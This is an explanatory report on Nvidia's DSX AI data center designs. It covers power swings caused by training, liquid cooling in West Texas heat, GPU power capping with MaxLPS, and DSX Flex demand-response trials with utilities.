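Conventional transformers are in more immediate shortage. In mid-2025, TrendForce put the average wait at about two and a half years for a large transformer and four to five years for one in the 345 to 765 kV class. IREN's Childress site connects to a 345 kV line. Moving to 800 VDC wouldn't shorten this wait, because every version still needs a substation to lower the grid's voltage.

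### Why training makes power use swing

A large training job runs on thousands of GPUs in sync. Each GPU processes its share of the data, and then they all exchange results before any of them can start the next round. GPUs use much less power while they wait for the exchange, and then they all start work again at once. An ordinary data center runs thousands of unrelated tasks, so the rises and falls in their power use mostly cancel out.

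The change is large and almost immediate. The power draw of an H100, an older Nvidia GPU, falls by 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for training racks. A whole rack swings between about 30% and 100% of full power, according to Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*. Since an H100 draws up to 700 watts, 50,000 of them on one job could drop from 35 MW to 7 MW and return moments later. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) found that when one job uses most of a large cluster of GB200s, a Blackwell model, the swings of individual GPUs add up to large swings for the whole site. Answering users' questions causes smaller swings because fewer servers work in step.

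Power plants have to match demand at every moment. Their generators are heavy spinning machines, and a sudden rise in demand slows them slightly until the controls respond. Generators in different parts of a grid tend to swing against each other at natural rhythms, typically between once every ten seconds and twice a second. If a data center's demand rises and falls at one of these rhythms, it can make the swings larger, as regular pushes do on a playground swing. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) examines this effect in models of three grids. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) argues that rapid swings also wear out turbine shafts, which take a long time to replace.

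Much of this evidence comes from models, and a strong grid can absorb a power swing that would disrupt a weak one. But *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists recent disturbances involving data centers and other large computing sites, and *EasyRider* reports that some developers have failed to get approval for new data centers because of the instability that training can cause. Sudden disconnection is also a danger. If a site of several gigawatts drops off the grid, power plants are left producing far more power than the remaining customers need.

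### Capacitors, batteries and useless calculations

Operators can smooth the swings with stored energy or with software. Capacitors react fastest but store little energy. Each 18.3 kW power supply in Nvidia's power rack can store 1,200 joules, which would last about 66 milliseconds at full power. That can soften sudden jumps but can't cover a pause of several seconds.

Batteries can cover longer gaps. Filling a 28 MW dip for ten seconds takes about 78 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric car's battery holds. But the batteries have to absorb or deliver 28 MW almost at once, so a site needs many of them. *EasyRider* puts energy storage in each rack and spreads an 80% drop over tens of seconds, without changing the training software. Nvidia prefers a small amount of storage in the rack and large batteries at the grid connection for slower changes. Fluence's *Vera Rubin DSX AI Factory Reference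 Design* offers batteries for this purpose and to keep a site running through brief drops in grid voltage.

The software method keeps the GPUs' power use up by giving them useless calculations while they wait. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that this slowed the real work by less than 3% on the GB200 cluster. The method needs no new equipment, but the site pays for electricity that produces nothing. DSX also has software that limits how much power the GPUs draw.

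Nvidia leaves the size of the site's batteries to the builder, its suppliers, the grid operator and regulators, though they may have little choice because of the requirements for connecting to the grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes requirements that limit how far a site's demand may swing, with limits that depend on the frequency of the swings. A company may therefore need batteries before it is allowed to use all the power in its grid agreement for training.

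## How does a DSX site remove the heat?

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so a building with 200 MW of computers has to remove about 200 MW of heat day and night. In the standard DSX design, liquid picks up the heat at the chips, and pipes carry it to large radiators outdoors. The liquid enters the racks at 45 °C (113 °F), which is warm enough for outdoor air to do most of the cooling in many climates. Cooling this way is harder in West Texas, where IREN has its largest sites.

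### From the chip to the outdoor air

A cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside, sits on each chip, and coolant flows through the channels. The coolant is three parts water to one part propylene glycol, a kind of antifreeze. It enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C, according to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. It then flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU) in a service area beside the hall. Inside the CDU, thin metal plates separate the coolant from the building's water, so heat passes into the water but the liquids don't mix. This lets the operator keep the coolant very clean without treating all the building's water to the same standard.

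The facility water carries the heat to a central plant and then to dry coolers, where fans blow outdoor air across finned tubes, as in a car radiator. When the air is too hot, refrigeration machines called chillers help by using electricity to move heat from the water into a hotter stream, which the dry coolers can still cool.

Heat flows only from warmer to cooler, so each stage of cooling must run a few degrees colder than the one it takes heat from. In *High-Efficiency Cooling for the 1 GW AI Factory*, a design by the cooling equipment maker Trane, the coolant distribution unit (CDU) needs facility water at 41 °C or less to deliver coolant at 45 °C. A DSX building also has a circuit of cooler water for air handlers, because some support equipment still relies on air cooling.

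### Why Vera Rubin racks have no fans

Until 2024 most of Nvidia's systems were air-cooled, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia has bought into a third land and power company this month*. Blackwell's NVL72 racks needed liquid cooling for the processors but used fans for the other parts. Rubin is the first generation that Nvidia sells only with liquid cooling.

The main reason is that a liter of water takes up about 3,500 times as much heat as a liter of air for the same rise in temperature. Nvidia plans for a peak of 227 kW in each Vera Rubin rack. Removing that much heat with a coolant that warms by 10 °C would take about 19 cubic meters of air a second, or 5.4 liters of water. Air cooling also needs bulky heat sinks. Nvidia says that without them, a system that took up six units of rack height fits in two, so more GPUs can sit close together.

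### How much water has to flow

The flow follows from one formula:

heat = flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy that warms a kilogram of a substance by one degree, about 4.18 kilojoules for water. A megawatt is 1,000 kilojoules a second, so for a rise of 10 °C:

1,000 ÷ (4.18 × 10) ≈ 24 kilograms, or 24 liters, a second

Manufacturers' figures agree with this. Trane specifies 14,878 liters a minute for a 10.24 MW chiller with a 10 °C rise, or 24.2 liters a second per megawatt. Nvidia's minimum works out to 25 for the rack loop, where the mixture of water and glycol holds slightly less heat than pure water.

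A 200 MW building phase, the size of the first halls at IREN's Sweetwater 1, therefore needs to circulate about 4,800 liters of water a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under nine minutes. Trane considers a single chiller plant for a 1 GW site impractical because the pipes, valves and pumps would be too large. It divides the load into blocks of about 100 MW, typically with 48-inch pipes, so 200 MW would take two blocks. The Next Web puts the requirement at one CDU for every one to three megawatts, so the phase would also need 67 to 200 CDUs, plus spares.

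For sites that use MaxLPS, Nvidia recommends sizing the cooling at the racks for full power but the facility water loop for a lower power setting. The loop then can't cool every rack at full power at once, so the site depends on power-management software to stay within both its cooling and electrical limits.

### 45 °C coolant and West Texas summers

In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of the coming racks, "No water chillers are necessary." Shares in some chiller makers fell by as much as 10%, according to Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers* (2026). IBM had already cooled a prototype supercomputer with 60 °C coolant 16 years earlier, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's latest trick for cooling its data center hardware is hot water*.

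Nvidia's facilities design still includes chillers. Ali Heydari, who directs Nvidia's work on data center cooling, says some climates might require them for about 1% of the year. But Nvidia's overview of MaxLPS says a site in Arizona may need some extra cooling for much of the year and chillers in the worst heat, while one in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year.

A dry cooler can't cool water below the temperature of the air. *When Does Adiabatic Cooling Outperform Dry Cooling?* (Mokkapati and Das, 2026) assumes that the water stays at least 1.1 °C warmer. If the CDUs need water at 41 °C, dry coolers alone can supply it until the air reaches about 40 °C (104 °F) at best. Real coolers often need a wider gap, and hot exhaust from a large bank of them can warm the air they take in.

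Abilene, about 40 miles east of Sweetwater, reached 113 °F (45 °C) on 21 August 2024, its highest temperature since records began there in 1886, according to the National Weather Service's *Climate and Weather Summary for August 2024* (2024). That equals the DSX supply temperature, so dry coolers alone could not have kept the coolant cool enough. They could still have removed some of the heat, because the facility water would return from the racks at about 51 °C.

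Such extremes are rare, so 100 °F is a more useful threshold for estimating how often the chillers would run. Abilene averages 19 days a year at 100 °F or more, with a record of 81 in 2011, according to the National Weather Service. San Angelo LIVE!'s *San Angelo Records 40 days of 100-degree Heat this Year* (2026) reported 50 such days in Abilene by early September 2026. The table assumes that dry coolers cannot provide enough cooling above 100 °F and that the temperature stays above that threshold for five hours on each of these days.

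| Period | Days at 100 °F or more | Estimated hours | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1991–2020 | 19 | 95 | 1.1% |
| 2026, to 9 September | 50 | 250 | 2.9% |
| 2023 | 66 | 330 | 3.8% |
| 2011 | 81 | 405 | 4.6% |

On these rough assumptions, Heydari's 1% fits an average year but is too low for a hot one. Mokkapati and Das's model also supports using dry cooling for most of the year in at least part of West Texas. In the model, dry cooling works in El Paso even at a temperature that the air exceeds for only 35 hours a year, although it fails in Phoenix and Las Vegas.

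Even so, a chiller that runs only during the hottest 100 hours of the year still needs power set aside for those hours. Warm coolant therefore cuts the site's annual energy use more than it cuts the power capacity needed for cooling, unless the operator finds another way to handle hot afternoons. The operator could spray water into the air entering the coolers. ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles*, guidance from an association of building engineers, says such help is necessary in extreme heat. The operator could also reduce the computers' power use.

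Some designers use much cooler liquid. Trane's example design for Albuquerque, New Mexico, supplies the racks at 30 °C, so its chillers have to run even in much milder weather. Trane sells chillers, so it has an interest in this approach, but cooler liquid also gives the operator more time to react when something fails.

### Closed loops, evaporation and energy

A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating some of its water. In dry climates this can cool the remaining water well below the air temperature. It usually takes less electricity than dry cooling, but the operator has to keep adding water. Evaporating one liter removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing a megawatt of heat for a year would evaporate around 3.5 million gallons. Nvidia's figure for conventional sites with cooling towers is 2.6 million gallons per megawatt each year, which is plausible if they don't always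 run at full load. At that rate, 200 MW would require 520 million gallons a year.

IREN says its data centers "don't evaporate water for cooling" and that Childress doesn't rely on the local water supply for cooling (Roberts, 2026, *Responsible Data Center Growth*). In a July post on X, Roberts estimated that filling and topping up a 200 MW site takes as much water a year as three households use (copied to an internet forum by econjack, 2026, *Does Anyone Know More About IREN*). That is about 330,000 gallons, based on a typical American household's 300 gallons a day. The estimate is believable for a sealed system, but IREN would need to publish meter readings to confirm it.

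A site with a closed loop in the building can still use water, because the loop can pass its heat to a cooling tower that evaporates water outside. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* includes cooling towers for the same racks that Nvidia pairs with dry coolers. Schneider Electric (2025) used coolers with a water spray in a design for the earlier GB200 racks.

Mokkapati and Das used a model to compare dry coolers against this kind of spray at 12 American sites. Mokkapati works for a cooling company. Spraying cut the outdoor coolers' electricity use by a median of about 30%, but used 8 to 56 gallons of water for each kilowatt-hour saved. US power plants use an average of about half a gallon to generate a kilowatt-hour, so dry cooling uses much less water overall, even counting the water used to generate its extra electricity.

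| Published figure | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PUE near 1.10 with liquid cooling, about 1.4–1.6 for traditional designs | ASHRAE | General estimate |
| Average PUE of 1.1 at the air-cooled Prince George site | IREN | Operator's figure, no method given |
| 30% less electricity for outdoor coolers with a spray | Mokkapati and Das | Model |
| Over $4 million a year in energy and water savings at a 50 MW site | Nvidia | Company estimate |
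| Cooling water cut from 2.6 million gallons per megawatt a year to near zero | Nvidia | Company estimate for favorable climates |

None of these figures comes from a full year of published measurements at a Vera Rubin site. Prince George matches the best liquid-cooled designs on PUE partly because it is in a cool part of British Columbia. PUE also counts the fans inside servers as computing equipment, which makes air cooling look more efficient than it is.

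### Converting a bitcoin hall

A bitcoin hall is a simple building where fans pull outdoor air past rows of mining machines. These machines tolerate dust and wide temperature swings better than GPU servers do. To install air-cooled GPUs, the owner has to filter the air, control its temperature and keep hot exhaust away from the intakes. The hall also needs a fast network, backup power and new wiring for fewer, more powerful racks.

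IREN's *Prince George* page puts the limit for such a hall at 70 kW per rack. The site has 50 MW for more than 23,000 GPUs installed or on order, or about 2.2 kW per GPU, so a full rack would hold about 32. Racks of this size can still do a lot of useful work. In March IREN (2026) said it would put more than 50,000 B300 GPUs, a Blackwell model, into air-cooled halls at Mackenzie and Childress. Nvidia also has a contract with IREN for air-cooled capacity.

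But these halls can't host NVL72 racks, which need liquid cooling and more power. A GB300 rack uses about twice as much power as Prince George allows per rack, and a Vera Rubin rack about three times as much. The owner could place a cabinet beside each rack to pass the coolant's heat into the room, but the hall's air system would then have to remove it. A full conversion means adding CDUs, pipes, pumps and outdoor coolers, and possibly a stronger floor, since ASHRAE links the weight of AI racks to a shift toward reinforced concrete slabs. IREN chose to build a new 10 MW liquid-cooled building at Prince George alongside the air-cooled ones. Without this kind of work, an air-cooled hall can't switch to Rubin when its current GPUs become outdated.

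### When the flow stops

A rack can run for only seconds after its coolant stops flowing. If a 227 kW rack held 50 liters of coolant, the liquid would warm by about 1 °C every second at full power, and the chips would heat up faster because still liquid doesn't carry their heat away. GPUs slow down or switch off when they get too hot, which protects the hardware but interrupts the job.

The operator has more time if the pumps keep running and only the chillers stop. Trane's chillers take 43 to 76 seconds to restart after a power failure. To keep the water from warming by more than 5 °C in 76 seconds, a site needs about 3,600 liters of it for each megawatt, or 730,000 liters for 200 MW. That would fill about 620 meters of 48-inch pipe, so the site's pipes could hold much of the water, and Trane suggests storage tanks for the rest.

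Nvidia's design relies on this stored cooling until the generators start. The GPUs have no UPS, so in a grid failure they would stop producing heat almost at once. A builder that adds batteries to keep the GPUs running also has to keep their coolant moving. At a standard site, a failed pump or closed valve is more dangerous than a grid failure because the GPUs still have power and keep producing heat. The design includes spare CDUs for such faults.

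Leaking coolant can damage electronics. DSX Exchange can pass on a leak alarm, but the building also needs valves to isolate the affected rack and some way to contain the liquid. Particles, corrosion and bacteria can also gradually block the narrow channels in a cold plate, so a chip may overheat even while the main pumps are working normally. Trane filters the rack loop to 25 microns, about a third of the width of a human hair, and offers to flush new pipes before a site opens.

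West Texas also gets cold enough to freeze water in outdoor pipes. The temperature in Abilene fell to 9 °F (−13 °C) in February 2025, according to the National Weather Service. Trane recommends either adding antifreeze or heating exposed equipment. Antifreeze reduces how much heat the water can carry, so a builder may prefer to confine it to a small separate loop outdoors.

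## How does DSX software control a site's power use?

DSX software controls a site's power use mainly through power caps, which limit how much power each GPU may draw. MaxLPS uses caps to run more GPUs on a fixed supply. DSX Flex uses them to reduce the whole site's demand for minutes or hours when the grid is short of power. Both work because lowering a chip's cap usually reduces its speed by a smaller percentage than its power use, at least until the cap gets quite low.

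### How a power cap slows a chip

A clock inside the GPU sets the pace of its work and ticks more than a billion times a second. When software sets a cap, the GPU monitors its own power draw and slows the clock until the draw fits under the cap. A slower clock also lets the chip run at a lower voltage, which saves even more power. The power a chip uses to switch its circuits is roughly:

power = constant × voltage² × clock speed

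Lowering the clock speed and the voltage by 10% each reduces switching power by 27%, to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of its old level. The savings shrink at lower caps because the voltage can't go below a certain minimum and some current leaks through the chip at any clock speed.

Many jobs slow down even less than the clock does, because GPUs often wait for data from memory and a slower clock makes little difference while they wait. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that capping the power of an H200, an Nvidia GPU from before Blackwell, slows its computing cores but leaves its memory at almost full speed. Jobs that depend mostly on memory therefore lose little speed under a cap, and less than jobs that depend mostly on arithmetic.

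*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested the H100 and H200 on matrix multiplication, the arithmetic-heavy operation that is the main calculation in neural networks. With power caps between 500 and 700 watts, each extra 100 watts brought only about 10% more performance. Lowering the cap from 700 to 500 watts therefore cuts power by 29% and performance by about 17%. Below 400 watts, performance fell much faster.

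A memory-heavy job can have a sudden drop instead. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured how fast a language model on Blackwell GPUs answered one request at a time.

| Cap per GPU | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 600 W | About 48 |
| 500 W | About 48 |
| 400 W | About 48 |
| 300 W | About 15 |

The two highest caps had no effect because each GPU drew only about 420 watts. With a 300-watt cap, each token took 3.1 times as long and 2.5 times as much energy. But when the same system handled four requests a second, it used about 4% less energy per token with the 300-watt cap than with the 400-watt cap. The best cap depends on the job, so Nvidia supplies ready-made power profiles for common types of work.

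### Sharing one supply among more racks

Designers traditionally reserve enough power for every rack to run at its maximum at once. Most racks draw less than that most of the time, so some of the reserved power goes unused. Nvidia has two fixed power settings for its GPUs, MaxP for the highest power and MaxQ for the best performance per watt. MaxLPS instead changes power limits continually, so that a busy rack can use power that a quieter one doesn't need.

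Suppose a site has 22.7 MW for its GPU racks, enough for 100 Vera Rubin racks at Nvidia's planning figure of 227 kW each. If the owner installs 140 racks on the same supply, each can average only 71% of its rated power:

1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.71

0.71 × 227 kW ≈ 162 kW

If the 140 racks draw an average of 150 kW, the total is 21 MW and none of them has to slow down. If half the racks draw their full 227 kW, the other half can draw only 97 kW each. If all the racks ran at full power at once, they would draw 31.8 MW, about 9 MW more than the site has, so the software would have to throttle them.

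Dynamic Power Software, the control program inside MaxLPS, does this in a loop that runs every few seconds:

1. It reads the power draw of the GPUs and racks.
2. It looks for GPUs that are drawing less than their limits allow.
3. It lowers those limits and raises the limits of GPUs that could use more.
4. It checks that the whole group is still within its power budget.

The program sends each new limit to a small management chip in the server. It doesn't decide which jobs run where. It also adjusts limits too slowly to handle spikes that last milliseconds, so power supplies and other hardware have to absorb those.

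This arrangement makes the software part of the site's electrical planning. Nvidia recommends sizing the local wiring for MaxP so that any single rack can still run at full power. It calls the software's response to emergencies "best-effort" and leaves protection of the site to circuit breakers and building controls. If the software failed to lower the power limits in time, a breaker might cut off whole rows of racks.

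### What "up to 40%" means

Nvidia's figure of up to 40% more GPUs is a projection for Vera Rubin, and Nvidia says its Vera Rubin tests are still in progress. Nvidia illustrates the figure with 400 GPUs per megawatt of site power at a PUE of 1.1, which works out to 164 kW per rack, or 72% of 227 kW. The 40% therefore seems to come from much the same arithmetic as the example above.

In August 2026 Nvidia published test results for two systems. Both tests used inference, the work of answering users' requests with a finished model.

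| | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Power reserved per rack before | 125 kW | 136 kW |
| Power reserved per rack with MaxLPS | 90 kW | 101 kW |
| Extra racks on the same power | 39% | 35% |
| Gain in performance per watt | About 50% | 30–40% |

Nvidia says the racks kept their throughput at the lower power. If so, 35% to 39% more racks would give about that much more output, so the claim holds up well for these two jobs. But the starting point for Vera Rubin, 136 kW, is strangely low, at only 60% of the 227 kW that Nvidia uses to plan such a rack. Nvidia doesn't explain the difference, so the result is hard to apply to a site with a more demanding mix of work.

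Nvidia has also published smaller figures. In May 2026 it presented slides at ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. The slides, *Increasing Compute Density Agentic and Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), break down the power use of a 1-gigawatt site. Facility overhead takes about 200 MW, and the difference between MaxP and MaxLPS accounts for another 100 MW. Recovering that 100 MW would raise useful power from 700 to 800 MW, a gain of 14%. Three months later, Nvidia called the same 10% of site power "rack losses" and counted the unused reserve separately.

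The earlier target for DSX Boost was lower too, at 30%, which an operator could also take as a cut in power use, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia says its power profiles, now part of MaxLPS, let a power-limited data center do up to 13% more work. Because that figure measures output, it is a better guide to what a customer would gain from tuning GPUs alone.

Operators can check the claim on their own machines. Nvidia's *Inference power pilot* explains how to run three racks without the software, then four with it on the same total power. For GB300 racks the budget is 405 kW, so each of the four averages about 101 kW instead of 135 kW. Each run lasts at least an hour. To pass, the four racks must produce more in total than the three did, stay within the power budget and answer users about as quickly. Nvidia describes 40% more computing as "only" a starting point for experiments.

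### Where the gain shrinks

Training benefits less than inference because it keeps GPUs closer to full power. Colangelo and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of how much less. The researchers, who work for Emerald AI, a company that makes power-control software for data centers, put training jobs through 131 runs with caps from 200 to 700 watts per GPU. They gave each job a score:

score = percentage fall in power ÷ percentage fall in output

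The score is an average over the power caps tested. A score of 2 means that a 20% power cut reduces output by about 10%. A score of 1 means that output falls as fast as power, so adding GPUs on the same supply would not increase total output. All the jobs scored above 1, ranging from 1.10 to 2.67.

The table applies their typical scores to the 140 racks above, assuming all are busy and each gets 71% of its rated power. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them and so does less arithmetic per token. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular purpose.

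| Training job | Median score | Output lost per rack | Total output compared with 100 racks at full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 1.27 | 22% | 9% more |
| Mixture of experts, first training | 1.43 | 20% | 12% more |
| Mixture of experts, fine-tuning | 2.10 | 14% | 21% more |

These estimates are probably a little high. The scores count only GPU power, and the switches and other parts of a rack don't reduce their power use in proportion, so the GPUs would have to cut their power by more than 29%. The runs also lasted only 30 minutes, on 32 GPUs or fewer, and the highest score in the table is based on only four jobs. Still, an owner who trains dense models might plausibly get about 9% more output by buying 40% more GPUs, which is worthwhile only if power is very hard to get.

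The software can also shift very little power when a site runs one large training job, because the job's GPUs all need full power at the same moments. Slowing only some of them would make the rest wait.

Nvidia recommends that a site planned for training install fewer racks at first and fill the remaining positions later, as the site does more inference. The owner still has to build the space, network, wiring and cooling for the full number of racks from the start. If many users send inference requests at once, the software may have to slow the GPUs when demand is highest.

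The full gain also requires cooling with 45 °C liquid. Any chillers running on a hot West Texas afternoon would use some of the power that MaxLPS would otherwise give to GPUs. Dynamic Power Software also supports older systems, including the B300s that IREN has chosen for its air-cooled halls, but an existing hall needs spare cooling, network capacity and floor space before its owner can add racks.

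### From a grid request to slower GPUs

DSX Flex lets a utility ask a site to use less power for a set time. Nvidia's *DSX Flex 1.7.0* defines the messages. For example, a utility could ask a hypothetical 100 MW site to stay below 75 MW from 5 to 7 p.m.

1. **Signal.** The utility usually sends its request through a software company such as Emerald AI. That company publishes a load target on DSX Exchange with the limit of 75 MW, the start and end times, and the power feeds it applies to. A digital signature lets the site check who sent it.
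2. **Ranking.** The operator needs to know which jobs can wait. Emerald AI's program, Conductor, protects high-priority jobs and takes the power from the others. If urgent jobs use 40 MW, the remaining 60 MW has to fall to 35 MW, a cut of 42%.
3. **Slowing or moving.** MaxLPS lowers the limits of the chosen GPUs. Conductor can also have jobs paused or postponed until the night, and an operator with several sites can send users' requests to another region.
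4. **Checking.** Flex reports its progress to the software company. If the measured power is above the target, it sends an alert, which becomes critical when the excess passes 20%. The alert lists machines to cap or suspend, in order, but the operator's own software can override the list.
5. **Recovery.** When the target expires at 7 p.m., MaxLPS raises the limits again and paused jobs resume. This has to happen gradually, since 25 MW of demand that returned all at once could cause a new problem for the grid. The site's meter readings then determine whether it kept its commitment.

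An operator can also choose a gentler mode, in which Flex adjusts only the jobs that allow it. If that doesn't save enough power, the site stays above its target until other jobs end. This mode protects customers, but a utility can't rely on it in an emergency.

A good ranking also reduces the total loss of output. Colangelo and colleagues simulated sites with 100 training jobs each and cut each site's power by 30%. They compared cutting every job by the same percentage with a plan that took more power from the jobs whose output would fall least. Their plan closed 63% of the gap in output between the equal cut and a perfect one. It used only readings from the GPUs, which is useful because the software that manages power often doesn't know what kind of job is running.

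### Trials of flexible demand

The most detailed trial took place in December 2025 at a London site of the cloud company Nebius. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a white paper by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, reports the results. EPRI is an American research institute for the electricity industry, and National Grid owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales. The cluster had 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and drew 130 kW, less than a single GB300 NVL72 rack draws.

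Over five days, National Grid and EPRI sent 22 requests, some without warning. One simulated a British blackout in August 2019, when two power plants failed at almost the same time. The cluster cut its power by 30% within 40 seconds. In another surprise test, it reached a 40% cut in about a minute. The white paper compares this speed to that of industrial batteries, but batteries can respond in about a second. In other tests, the cluster held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. It met all of its 200-plus power targets.

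In a test that cut power by 10% for ten hours, the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal speed, while lower-priority jobs took most of the loss. That is a good result, but the test was mild. All the jobs were training or fine-tuning, so the test didn't show how a cut affects people waiting for answers from a model. EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* adds that Nebius had taken the cluster out of normal production for the tests.

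In an earlier trial in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2025, Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours. Its staff and partners described the trial in the journal *Nature Energy*. The company has also held trials in Virginia and Illinois, according to Nvidia's *Blowing Off Steam*. In that article, Steve Smith of National Grid says the London trial went further than the American ones because it measured all the computing equipment as well as the GPUs.

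On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced that Nscale had cut its GPU power by 25% in response to a grid signal. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Pushes Beyond Data Centers Into Energy, Robotics, and Quantum* (2026) describes this as "early testing" and does not give the test's size, duration or effect on computing jobs. A 25% cut in GPU power lowers a site's total demand by a smaller percentage. If GPUs use 60% of the site's electricity, demand falls by 15%, plus some savings on cooling.

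| Trial | Size | Power cut | Duration | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2025 | 256 GPUs | 25% | 3 hours | Within the service limits set for the trial |
| London, December 2025 | 96 GPUs, 130 kW | 10–40% | Up to about 10 hours | Top-priority jobs at 98.8% of normal speed in a 10% cut |
| Nscale, reported December 2026 | Not reported | 25% of GPU power | Not reported | Not reported |
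| Silicon Valley Power pilot, announced mid-2026 | Several megawatts | No result reported | No result reported | No result reported |
| Aurora, Virginia, planned for late 2026 | Nearly 100 MW | No result reported | No result reported | No result reported |

The pilot with Emerald AI and Silicon Valley Power, a Californian utility, is a commercial project. *The data centre learns to flinch*, a blog post about the pilot, advises readers to watch electricity tariffs instead of GPUs, because utilities have to reward flexible power use before many sites will offer it.

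These results are good evidence that software can make a small cluster follow a power target, but most come from companies with an interest in the outcome. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* notes that National Grid and Nvidia have invested in Emerald AI through their venture funds.

### The case for connecting flexible sites sooner

Grid planners normally have to assume that a large customer will draw its full power when the grid is most strained, such as on a cold winter evening. If the grid can't supply the extra power then, the customer waits for new lines or power plants, even though the grid has spare capacity for most of the year. A site that promises to use less power during the strained hours might not have to wait.

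A study from Duke University tried to estimate how much room this would create in the United States. As Nvidia (2025) summarizes it, the grid could take another 100 gigawatts of data centers if they cut their use by 25% for two hours at a time, for less than 200 hours a year. This would cost the owner very little computing time:

200 hours × 25% = 50 hours at full power

50 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 0.6%

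A site that waits a year for its grid connection loses all 8,760 hours, as much as it would lose in about 175 years of such cuts. An owner with GPUs ready to install would be better off accepting the cuts even if they were ten times larger. But a national total doesn't show whether the line to a particular site has spare capacity, and the grid may need help for longer than two hours.

Nvidia's *Efficiency at Scale* names six energy companies, including Constellation and NextEra, that plan to work with Nvidia and Emerald AI on flexible sites. National Grid says it will share the London data with regulators to help shape rules for faster connections. In its technical documents, Nvidia says flexibility can bring more power or earlier power "depending on the jurisdiction".

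Utilities still lack a standard way to give credit for flexibility. According to EPRI, they often study each flexible project as a special case and make very conservative assumptions. In March 2026 EPRI published the Flex MOSAIC framework, which sorts flexible sites into five classes by features such as how much warning they need and how far and how long they can cut power. More than 50 organizations have signed a letter of support, including Google, Meta and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, but their support doesn't oblige any utility to connect a site earlier.

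The trials in Phoenix and London tested whether computers can follow a signal. They couldn't test whether a utility would approve a new site sooner because of it, since the clusters already had power. Texas has its own rules for large loads, and these matter more to IREN than a British trial.

### Idle GPUs, customer contracts and scale

How much the owner loses depends on the terms of the connection. The 0.6% estimate assumes short, partial cuts. In Britain, a customer with a flexible connection may have to give up all its power during faults and other periods of strain, usually without payment, according to Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius. An owner without power for 200 hours in a year would lose 2.3% of that year's computing, and could lose more if the interruptions stopped long jobs. GPUs lose value quickly as new models appear, so their owners want to keep them busy.

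Contracts may be a bigger obstacle than the lost hours. A company such as IREN rents GPUs to customers who choose their own jobs and expect a certain level of service. It can't slow a customer's urgent work at a utility's request unless the contract allows it. It could offer a lower price to customers who accept occasional slowdowns. The London testers avoided this problem because they selected the jobs themselves.

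Larger sites face other difficulties. The London cluster ran dozens of jobs on 96 GPUs, so the software had many small jobs it could slow or pause. A large site may use most of its GPUs for one training job. The operator would then have to slow or stop the entire job, because there would be little low-priority work to take power from. A 100 MW site also has to coordinate its cooling with changes in computing, according to the white paper. These difficulties are an important reason to wait for results from Aurora, which would be more than 700 times the size of the London trial.

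MaxLPS and Flex also rely on the same spare power, so a site can't use the same megawatts both to run more racks and to keep slack for the grid. If an owner has installed 40% more racks and all of them are busy, each runs at 71% of its rated power. A 25% cut for the grid would bring that down to 54%, where a chip may lose speed quickly. In the Blackwell test above, single-request speed collapsed when the cap went from 400 watts to 300 watts, which is half the highest setting.

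An owner could use batteries to reduce grid demand without slowing the GPUs, so customers wouldn't notice. Cutting a 100 MW site's demand by 25% for two hours would require 50 MWh of storage. Batteries typically last two to four hours, which makes them less practical for a ten-hour shortage. A site that has promised longer cuts would still need generators or software such as Flex.

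## How are DSX sites simulated and prefabricated?

Nvidia wants builders to finish as much work as possible before construction starts on the site. Engineers test the design in software with DSX Sim. Factories then assemble and test parts of the data center, or whole containers of computers, while crews prepare the land. Data center builders used simulation and prefabrication before DSX existed.

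### What a digital twin contains

A digital twin is a software model that engineers use to predict how a real or planned object will behave. A data center's twin combines a 3D model of the building with data on the equipment inside. Electronic Design's *Cadence Collaborates with NVIDIA to Predict Data Center Power Demands* describes two design mistakes that can be expensive: building more than the available electricity can run, and building too little to use all of it.

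Power, cooling and computing engineers usually work in separate programs. If they design their systems one after another, problems may not appear until late in the project, according to Compare the Cloud's *Vertiv brings AI factory planning into NVIDIA Omniverse DSX*. In DSX they share one model in OpenUSD, a 3D file format that Pixar developed.

Eaton, Schneider Electric, Siemens, Trane and Vertiv are providing ready-made models, called SimReady assets, of generators, electrical equipment and cooling systems, according to Nvidia. Each maker starts with its own engineering drawings, simplifies the shapes and adds the data that simulations need. Nvidia's *SimReady Assets for DSX Digital Twins* describes two examples. The model of a GB300 rack has 27 properties, including a rated power of 136 kW, of which about 116 kW leaves as heat in the liquid and 19 kW as heat in the air. The model of a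 Vertiv coolant distribution unit has 81, including pump performance and cooling capacity under different conditions. Both models mark where pipes and cables connect, so an engineer can place them in a hall and simulate the whole system.

Specialist programs do most of the calculations.

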